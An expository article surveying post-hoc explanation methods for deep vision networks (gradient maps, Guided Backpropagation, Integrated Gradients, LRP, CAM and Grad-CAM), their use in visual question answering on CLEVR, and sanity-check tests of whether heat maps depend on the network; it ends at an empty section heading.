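# Post-hoc explanation of deep vision networks: heat maps, network dissection and natural-language explanations, and their limits for multi-step reasoning

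## Explanations extracted after training, and questions that take several steps

A deep vision network is a program that turns an image into an output, such as the name of an object or the answer to a question, through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, often millions of them, until the network gives the right outputs for example images. Nobody writes down the rules by which the network separates dogs from wolves, and reading through the numbers does not reveal them. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the network's behaviour that someone extracts after training, without changing the network. It may be a heat map laid over the image, a label for one part of the network, or a sentence in English. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, links the demand for such explanations to the use of vision networks in forensics,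 surveillance, driving and medical diagnosis, where people want to know the reasons for an output.

### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a colour image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network processes these grids with filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three pixels by three. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights. The grid of results is the filter's feature map, and each number in it is an activation.

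Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces one feature map. The next layer's filters run over all of those maps together, so they can respond to combinations of earlier patterns, such as two circles under a bar. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero, and at some points it shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. A unit, often called a neuron in the literature, is one channel of a layer, and its activations form one feature map. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) analyses VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, with 512 units in the last.

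The network still has to turn its final feature maps into a score for each class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, use about the simplest arrangement there is. Their network adds up each final feature map to get one number per unit, F, multiplies that number by a weight w that belongs to the class, and sums over the units:

S = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + …

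Suppose there are only two units, each with a map of four cells. One responds to wheels and has activations 0, 3, 0 and 1, which total 4. The other responds to leaves and has activations 2, 0, 0 and 0, which total 2. If the class "bicycle" has weight 2 for wheels and −1 for leaves, its score is 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6. If the class "tree" has these weights swapped, its score is −1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 0. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives bicycle a probability of about 99.8%. VGG-16 in its usual form has three further layers between the last feature maps and the scores. Zhou and colleagues removed such layers, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

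The gradient of a score measures how much the score changes when one value feeding into it changes slightly. In the bicycle example, the gradient for any wheel activation is 2, so raising the activation by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2. The calculation is longer for pixels, which are many layers further back, but backpropagation, the procedure used in training, works backwards through the layers and computes the gradient for every pixel in one pass.

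Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* why the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels can be treated as a measure of their importance. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of a pixel's weight would show how much that pixel matters. A deep network's score is far from a weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights in that approximation are the gradient. The approximation can fail for larger changes to the image. Suppose a score rises with the brightness of a region up to a ceiling, and the region is already well past the brightness at which the score stops rising. The gradient there is zero, although blacking out the region would wipe out the score.

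### Post-hoc and built-in explanation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else a person can learn from it. Lipton compares models to people, who explain their decisions in words although their brains are as opaque as any network. Such explanations can be useful even if they don't describe how the brain reached the decision.

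The alternative is to design the network so that its intermediate steps are visible. *Learning to Reason*, a 2017 paper on module networks, describes a system that breaks a question about an image into sub-tasks, gives each to a small network called a module, and predicts from the question how to connect the modules. Anyone can then see which modules ran and in what order. Akhtar calls building explanation into the design "ante-hoc". Lipton concedes that the division between this approach and post-hoc explanation is not absolute, and Akhtar notes that people may still need post-hoc tools to understand what an ante-hoc network produces.

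Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects post-hoc explanations for such decisions. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary, so every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its user cannot tell where. Rudin instead recommends models that are interpretable from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against taking that recommendation at face value, because "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, a mechanism in which the network computes a grid of weights that determine how much each part of the input counts. Researchers had treated these weights as built-in explanations until later tests cast doubt on them. The warning seems right, and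 it also applies to modular networks, since a module named "find" may have learned to do something else.

Post-hoc methods nevertheless dominate the work on vision. Akhtar attributes this partly to a widespread belief that interpretable networks must be less accurate, but found no rigorous study supporting it. A simpler attraction is that post-hoc methods do not change the network's accuracy.

### Where, what and why

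Post-hoc methods explain different things about a network. A heat map, or saliency map, is an image-sized grid of scores that shows how much each region counted towards an output. Unit labels describe the kind of thing that makes a unit's activations rise. The 2017 paper *Network Dissection* proposed a method of the same name, which finds these labels by comparing units with a large set of labelled images. Bau and colleagues later applied the method to a VGG-16 trained to name scenes such as runways and hangars, and found that unit 150 responds to airplanes, although the training data contained no label for airplanes. To explain in words why a network made a decision, researchers usually train a second network to write a sentence that justifies it.

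Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Rudin prints a photograph of a husky with two heat maps, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, so the location of the evidence does not distinguish the two labels. In other cases the maps differ. Zhou and colleagues mapped a single photograph of a domed building, and the map for "dome" concentrated on the round top while the map for "palace" concentrated on the flat lower part. Even these maps do not show what the network computed from the pixels in those regions.

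### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An experiment in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) shows how an explanation can have one without the other. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. In one version of the data, they also put a coloured square in the top left corner, which matched the garment's class in up to 95% of the training images. The network learned to rely on the square, and did better when given the square alone than when given the garment alone. A faithful heat map for this network would highlight the corner, even though people would find one that highlights the garment more convincing.

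Dembinsky and colleagues then trained networks with an added penalty for heat maps that highlighted areas outside the garment. Averaged over this and other planted cues, the share of the map's total score that fell on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy on images where the cue no longer matched the class rose by at most 1.6 points. Blanking out everything except the garment during training worked better, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, presumably because it removed the square instead of discouraging maps from showing it.

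Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore doesn't test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if the judges already understood the model, nobody would need the explanation. The usual alternative is to alter the input and measure how the model's score changes, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are *sufficiency*, how little the score drops when only the highlighted part of the input remains, and *comprehensiveness*, how much it drops when that part is removed.

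Explanations of the same output can conflict. Suppose a network's score for "kitchen" is 0.9 whenever an oven and a sink are both visible, 0.6 when a fridge is visible without that pair, and 0.1 for a sink alone. For an image containing all three objects, one explanation might highlight the fridge and another the sink.

| Explanation | Score with only this object left | Score with this object removed |
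|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sink | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The fridge is the better explanation by sufficiency, since it keeps more of the original 0.9, but the sink is better by comprehensiveness, because removing the fridge does not lower the score. Both measures are valid, but they test different claims about the network. Calling a method faithful therefore means little until one knows which test it passed, and Jacovi and Goldberg would add that the result should be a matter of degree.

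### Visual question answering and CLEVR

The networks discussed so far output a single label. In visual question answering (VQA), the network receives an image and a question in ordinary language and has to answer in words. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task, with a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) gives "How many dogs are there?" and "Is it raining?" as examples of VQA questions. The survey also reports that about 56% of the yes/no questions in that first large dataset have the answer "yes", and that the most common answer to a number question is "2", so a network can answer a fair number of questions correctly without using the image.

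Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built *CLEVR* to prevent such shortcuts. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. CLEVR consists of 100,000 computer-rendered scenes and about a million generated questions. Each scene contains three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours. Since software places the objects, their properties and positions are known exactly. One object counts as "left" of another if it lies further left on the ground, relative to the direction the camera faces, however far apart the two are.

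Every question also comes with a program, a chain of elementary functions that computes the right answer from the list of objects. Take an example that Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) use in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*. The question first points out a small gray block and then asks, "are there any spheres to the left of it?" Here "block" is a synonym for cube. In CLEVR's functions the program reads, from the inside out:

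`exist(filter_shape(sphere, relate(left, unique(filter_shape(cube, filter_color(gray, filter_size(small, scene())))))))`

Now imagine a scene with five objects. From left to right they are a large red metal sphere (A), a small gray rubber cylinder (B), a small gray rubber cube (C), a large gray metal cube (D) and a small green metal sphere (E).

| Sub-task | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the block | `scene` | A, B, C, D, E |
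| | `filter_size`, small | B, C, E |
| | `filter_color`, gray | B, C |
| | `filter_shape`, cube | C |
| | `unique` (checks that exactly one object is left) | C |
| Move to the region on its left | `relate`, left | A, B |
| Keep the spheres | `filter_shape`, sphere | A |
| Test whether any exist | `exist` | yes |

This procedure depends on the block, even though the result no longer includes it by the sixth function. The sphere that determines the answer enters the working set only because of the block's position.

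The program is one correct way to reach the answer, but a trained network may use another. A network that merely checked for spheres anywhere in the image would also answer "yes" here. If sphere A were removed, the right answer would become "no", but this network would still answer "yes" because sphere E remains. Johnson and colleagues measured how common such shortcuts are by removing functions from a program for as long as the answer stayed the same. On questions about an object's properties, steps that could be skipped without changing the answer did not make a question harder. The accuracy of the networks they tested was unrelated to the length of the full program but fell as the shortened program got longer.

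Those networks, from 2016, did no better than chance when asked whether two objects shared a property. By 2018 the best networks answered about 99% of CLEVR's questions correctly. Researchers still use the dataset because the steps needed to answer each question are known. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (June 2026) trains a model on CLEVR to break questions into sub-questions, and *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) applies logical rules to lists of objects much like the one above. Unlike assigning a label such as "bicycle", answering the gray-block question involves several sub-tasks, and Hu and colleagues object that a single heat map "may not tell the full story" of how a model handles such a question.

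## Grad-CAM and other heat maps computed from gradients

Grad-CAM dates from 2016 and is still the usual baseline for new heat-map methods in vision. It combines the gradient of an output score with the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, which still record roughly where things are in the image. It draws on several earlier methods, most of which fixed one fault in another method but left others.

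### The gradient map and two altered rules

The gradient map is the simplest of these methods. A colour pixel has three gradients, one per colour, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude:

M = max(|∂S/∂r|, |∂S/∂g|, |∂S/∂b|)

Here S is the class score before the softmax, and r, g and b are the pixel's red, green and blue values. To test whether the maps pick out objects, they entered a 2013 localisation contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They treated the top 5% of map values as object and the bottom 30% as background, let a colour-based program assign the remaining pixels, and drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had learned from example boxes. Their network was trained only on class labels, so it must have learned something about where objects are.

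*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a method called Deconvnet to show which pattern in an image triggers a particular unit. Deconvnet keeps one activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and runs the network backwards. Where the network had kept only the largest value in a neighbourhood (max pooling), Deconvnet returns the signal to the position of that value. It then sets negative values to zero and applies flipped versions of the layer's filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure matches ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the step between layers that sets negative values to zero.

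Let h be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, and let G be the signal that reaches the same ReLU in the backward pass. The brackets below equal 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise.

| h | G | Gradient: G × [h > 0] | Deconvnet: G × [G > 0] | Guided Backpropagation: G × [h > 0] × [G > 0] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
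| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvnet ignores h, so the image influences the result mainly through the recorded positions of the maxima. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max pooling, so it had no such positions to record, and Deconvnet produced no recognisable image structure for its higher layers. Their method, Guided Backpropagation, applies both conditions and gave sharp pictures with or without pooling.

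Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither altered rule computes a true gradient. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Guided Backpropagation highlights a pixel only if there is a path from it to the output along which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that, as a result, neither Deconvnet nor Guided Backpropagation can identify features that lower the output. The maps also change very little from one class to another. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied Guided Backpropagation to a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" looked almost the same.

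Zeiler and Fergus also tried a method that needs no gradients, called occlusion. They slid a gray square across an image and recorded the network's output at each position. Covering a pomeranian's face changed the top label to "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map of the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. Occlusion is a common reference for gradient methods because it measures an actual change in the output. However, it requires a separate run of the network for every position of the square.

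### From sensitivity to shares of the score

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which differs from how much the pixel contributes. If a score equals twice the brightness of a pixel, the gradient is 2 whether the pixel is dark or bright, although a bright pixel adds more to the score. Gradient times Input corrects for this by multiplying the two:

x × ∂S/∂x

The product estimates how much of the score would disappear if the pixel's value went to zero. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) report substantially better maps with this product than with the gradient alone. But the product is still zero wherever the gradient is zero, as in the earlier example of a region already too bright to raise the score further. Shrikumar and colleagues also trained a network to recognise DNA sequences containing two particular patterns together, and Gradient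 times Input missed one of the patterns. Their method, DeepLIFT, found both by comparing each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, handles zero gradients by looking at more than one point. It begins at a baseline input x′, usually a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual image x, averaging the gradient along the way:

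IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, i labels one input value, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The paper's example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the previous methods attribute nothing to x. Between the baseline of 0 and the input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the function's rise.

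Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions for all input features add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the network's output for the image x and for the baseline x′. In practice, estimating the average gradient along the path from x′ to x takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

A pixel that has the same value in the baseline and the image gets an attribution of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two values. With a black baseline, a completely black object therefore gets zero attribution, however much the network relies on it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list alternatives, such as a blurred copy of the image or an average over many baselines from the training data, and each can produce a different map.

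Completeness also does not determine how to divide the total. Suppose a score is the smaller of two values, which rise from 0 in the baseline to 1 and 3 in the input. Integrated Gradients attributes the score's whole rise of 1 to the first value. An older rule from economics averages over both orders in which the values could change and gives each value ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective". The same ambiguity will arise whenever an answer depends on two conditions at once.

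They nevertheless argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four replacements, each using a different set of requirements to single out the method.

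Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), from 2015, produces attributions that add up without following a path from a baseline. It takes the output score and divides it among the units below, one layer at a time, in proportion to what each unit contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

R is a unit's relevance, meaning its share of the score; a is its activation; and wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the layer above. Suppose unit j has a relevance of 10, and three units below it contribute 6, 2 and −3 to its activation, for a total of 5. Their shares of the relevance are 12, 4 and −6, which add up to 10. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the total is close to zero and the shares become very large, so a common version of the rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator.

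Excitation Backprop (2016) avoids the cancellation by ignoring connections with negative weights. It is the special case of LRP that counts only positive contributions. In the example, the shares become 7.5, 2.5 and 0, and since none is negative, one can treat them as probabilities. A contrastive version, c-MWP, reverses the signs of the class's weights, computes a second map and subtracts it from the first.

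Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the basic form of LRP gives the same result as Gradient times Input if the network's activation functions consist of straight segments, as ReLUs do, and the bias terms count as inputs, because the denominators then cancel between layers. Basic LRP therefore cannot solve the problem of zero gradients in such networks. The positive-only rule and other variants behave differently.

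### Class Activation Mapping and Grad-CAM

Class Activation Mapping (CAM) stops at the last feature maps instead of going back to the pixels. Zhou and colleagues designed it for the simple network described earlier, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the totals of the feature maps. Because the calculation consists only of additions and fixed weights, one can change the order and add up the units at each cell first:

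S = Σₖ wₖ × Σ_cells Aₖ = Σ_cells (Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Aₖ is the activation of unit k at a cell, and wₖ is the unit's weight for the class. The expression in brackets is the CAM value of the cell. In the bicycle example, the wheel map was 0, 3, 0, 1 with weight 2, and the leaf map was 2, 0, 0, 0 with weight −1. The CAM values of the four cells are therefore −2, 6, 0 and 2, which add up to the score of 6.

CAM works only if nothing but this weighted sum lies between the feature maps and the score. Other networks need rebuilding and retraining first, and CAM does not apply at all to a network that combines an image with a question. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the restriction by using gradients in place of the weights. Grad-CAM has three steps:

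1. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map in a chosen layer, and average it over the Z cells of each map: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ_cells ∂S/∂Aₖ.
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight αₖ and add up the results.
3. Set negative values to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).

The last step removes cells that count against the class, which often contain another object. In a network built for CAM, the gradient for the wheel unit is 2 at every cell, so its average is also 2. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same map as CAM except at the negative cells. If the network averages its feature maps instead of summing them, the weights differ by a constant factor, which disappears when the map is rescaled for display.

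Now suppose more layers lie between the same two feature maps and the bicycle score, so that the gradient varies from cell to cell.

| Cell | Wheel activation | Wheel gradient | Leaf activation | Leaf gradient | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Top right | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

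The wheel gradients average (0 + 4 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 1, and the leaf gradients average (−2 + 0 − 1 − 1) / 4 = −1. The weighted sum for each cell is therefore its wheel activation minus its leaf activation. The finished map highlights the top right strongly and the bottom right weakly.

For VGG-16 the map has only 14 by 14 cells, so it looks blurred when enlarged. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by the Guided Backpropagation picture, pixel by pixel, and call the product Guided Grad-CAM. For the photograph with the cat and the dog, Guided Grad-CAM shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog. The fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, whose rule does not compute a gradient.

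### Evidence on localisation, users and faithfulness

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether Grad-CAM locates objects. For each ImageNet validation image, they kept the cells above 15% of the map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected region, and compared it with the true box.

| Method | Localisation error, one guess | Localisation error, five guesses | Classification error, one guess |
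|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| Gradient map on VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP on VGG-16 | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |
| CAM on a modified VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |

Grad-CAM clearly beats the gradient map, but it leads CAM only slightly with one guess and trails it with five. The lead with one guess seems to come from more accurate classification, since the contest accepts a box only if the class is also right. Of the images that each network classified correctly, Grad-CAM located the object in about 62% and CAM in about 64%. Grad-CAM's advantage is that it works on the original network, which classifies more accurately than the modified network CAM needs.

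Some details of the method matter much more than others. In a simpler version of the test, leaving out the final ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. Taking the absolute value of each gradient lowered the error slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%, although Selvaraju and colleagues thought the resulting maps looked a bit worse.

They also tested Guided Grad-CAM in two studies with people. For the first, they chose photographs containing objects from exactly two categories and used each of four methods to visualise 90 image-category pairs. Forty-three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged which of the two categories a visualisation depicted, and each visualisation received nine ratings. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with Deconvnet and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. The improvement with Guided Grad-CAM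 is real, but its accuracy is still modest, since guessing would give 50%.

In the second study, on trust, 54 workers compared visualisations from VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, for images that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. People could pick out the better network from the visualisations alone, but they could mostly do so with Guided Backpropagation too. The study measures plausibility, since a rater may prefer the network with the tidier pictures.

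To measure faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps order the regions identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Grad-CAM scored 0.254 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.261, against 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than existing methods, which fits the ranking, but a correlation of about 0.25 leaves most of the order unexplained. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference, because networks rarely encounter the gray squares it uses during training.

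The maps did help expose bias in a training set. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on photographs from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on more balanced test images. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, so they checked the training data and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%. The map suggested that the network was relying on gender, and the improvement after retraining was better evidence of this than the map itself.

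In another experiment, they altered the photograph of the cat and the dog, imperceptibly to people, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the right animals, which they present as robustness. That interpretation calls for caution, because the network now gave both classes probabilities close to zero. A map for a class can therefore look convincing even when the network has rejected that class.

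### The first heat maps for visual question answering

Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, believed they were the first to study such maps for VQA. Their model processed the image with a convolutional network and the question with a recurrent network, which reads words in order, then combined the two results to choose an answer. They applied Guided Backpropagation to the model. They also covered each cell of a 16-by-16 grid over the image in turn and recorded how far the probability of the original answer fell. Removing words one at a time gave a similar map for the question. For "Is this a whole orange?", the word "whole" had the most influence on the answer "no".

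Across the dataset, question words such as "what" were the most likely to be the most important word in a question, followed by adjectives and nouns. Goyal and colleagues could also predict with 72% accuracy whether the model had answered correctly, based on how many times covering part of the input changed its answer.

Goyal and colleagues compared the image maps with data on 1,374 image-question pairs, for which people had sharpened the parts of a blurred image that they needed to answer the question. The rank correlation with these human maps was 0.292 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.173 for occlusion, while the correlation between people was 0.623. The researchers took this as a sign that the model may sometimes use relevant regions even though it has no built-in attention mechanism.

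Selvaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison with human maps using Grad-CAM and obtained 0.136, less than half the figure for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM scored lower even though it separates classes better and agrees more with occlusion in image classification. The lower score need not count against Grad-CAM, because a model can reach an answer from regions that a person would not use.

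The examples are more persuasive than the correlations. When the VQA model was asked the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, it scored many possible answers, and each score yields its own map. The map for "red" covered the lower part, the one for "yellow" covered the cap, and the one for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. When the model answered "tennis ball" to a question about what a person was hitting, the map suggested that it had used the surroundings instead of the ball. All of these maps show where the evidence for an answer lies, but a question about the colour of one object hardly tests whether a map can show how a network reasons from one object to another.

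### What one map adds together

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, so it loses their positions. In the two-by-two example, the wheel gradient at the bottom right was −1, so a stronger wheel activation there would lower the bicycle score. But the average over the map was +1, so Grad-CAM highlighted that cell as evidence for a bicycle. HiResCAM, one of the successors that Sarpong and Commey describe, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own cell. The four cells then get −4, 12, 0 and −1, and the bottom right correctly counts against the class.

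Averaging the gradients over each feature map also gives too little weight to small parts of an object. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Grad-CAM++* with three hypothetical 80-cell feature maps, each responding to a different part of an object. The gradient is 1 at every active cell and 0 elsewhere, and the maps have 15, 4 and 2 active cells. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part almost disappears although each of its cells matters just as much. The same can happen when several dogs in an image activate different units. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted one, which makes the three parts in the hypothetical example equally bright.

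Neither correction deals with a loss that comes from the gradient itself. By the chain rule, the gradient of a score with respect to an input is a sum over all the routes that connect them, and the contribution of each route is the product of the derivatives along it:

∂S/∂x = Σ_routes (product of the derivatives along the route)

In the earlier question about whether there are any spheres to the left of the small gray block, a pixel on the block might affect the score for "yes" by two routes, one through units that locate the block and another through units that detect spheres. If the first route contributes 6 and the second −2, the gradient is 4, the same as in a network with a single route contributing 4. If the contributions were 6 and −6, the gradient would be zero and the pixel would not show on the map, even though both sub-tasks use it.

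Grad-CAM starts from a layer of feature maps, but it still sums over every path from that layer to the answer. The VQA models of 2016 combined the question with the image only after the last convolutional layer, so everything that depended on the question, including any division into sub-tasks, happened in the part of the network that the gradient compresses into one number per cell. LRP in its basic form has the same limitation. The proof by Shrikumar and colleagues shows this, because the denominators cancel and leave a sum over the intermediate units.

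Integrated Gradients leaves out a network's internal steps by design. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, whatever happens inside them. They reject LRP and DeepLIFT partly for breaking this rule. The requirement makes sense for someone who wants to know how outputs depend on inputs, but it means the method cannot distinguish a network that finds the block first from one that reaches identical answers in another way. They acknowledge that the method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

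Grad-CAM could still produce heat maps for separate steps. Selvaraju and colleagues note that it can start from any differentiable value in a network, so one could compute one map for the block and another for the spheres. But one would need to know which internal values represent those results, and an ordinary network does not label them.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Gradient methods are still widely used, though researchers have modified them for newer networks. Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey covers a family of methods derived from CAM. LayerCAM combines maps from several layers to obtain finer detail. Score-CAM uses no gradients and masks the image with each feature map in turn to see how the score changes. Sarpong and Commey mainly argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as a baseline or a way of removing features, and that researchers should report these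 assumptions along with the map.

*On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) compared seven methods on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, using paintings and the names of things in them. It still included Grad-CAM as "the canonical baseline", but Grad-CAM did badly. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 30% of the total area the two covered.

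| Method | Correct boxes, ArtDL paintings | Correct boxes, IconArt paintings |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 52.3% | 28.8% |
| LeGrad | 43.8% | 27.2% |
| Score-CAM | 35.6% | 24.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 26.8% | 13.9% |

CLIP Surgery changes how CLIP processes the image when computing the map. LeGrad is a gradient method for transformers, the architecture behind most current vision-language models. In a separate study, 33 participants marked the relevant regions in seven artworks and then ranked the maps by how well they matched those regions. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM consistently ranked near the bottom.

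These results show that Grad-CAM is poor at locating things in paintings with CLIP, but not that its maps are unfaithful to the model. LeGrad ran on a different version of CLIP from the other methods, so part of the gap may come from the network. Schneider also points out that no method can find a concept the model has not learned, and suspects that CLIP has not learned "thief", for which the maps of a crucifixion scene were inconsistent. Grad-CAM is still much faster than Score-CAM. It needs one forward and one backward pass per map, whereas Score-CAM needs 3,072 forward passes on the version of CLIP that Schneider used.

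Guided Backpropagation has fared worse among specialists, because its maps stay much the same when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers.

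## Testing whether heat maps depend on the network

A heat map that explains a network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned that requirement into two tests, and Guided Backpropagation failed both. Researchers have since disputed how much passing or failing these tests proves.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

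One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers and compares the heat maps for the same image before and after. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers successively, from the one that outputs the class scores down towards the pixels, and computed a new map at each stage. They call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

In the other test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a new network on the result. Such a network can only memorise the labels. It reached more than 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If its heat maps match those of a properly trained network, the maps give no information about how images relate to labels.

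They randomised Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one not, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They compared maps by rank correlation, computed once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values. They also used two measures from image processing: the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, and a measure that compares the directions of their edges. All of these measures are 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

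Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change, however many layers were random. In one example, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same map of a child's X-ray for a network trained to estimate bone age and for a network with entirely random weights. With shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit. Guided Grad-CAM has the same weakness because it takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation. People in the trust study described earlier had used that detail to judge networks.

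Grad-CAM passed the randomization test less clearly than its reputation suggests. After the weights of Inception v3 were randomized, its maps stayed about as similar to the original maps, measured by SSIM, as those of Guided Backpropagation, which failed the test.

### Edges, and the signs of Integrated Gradients

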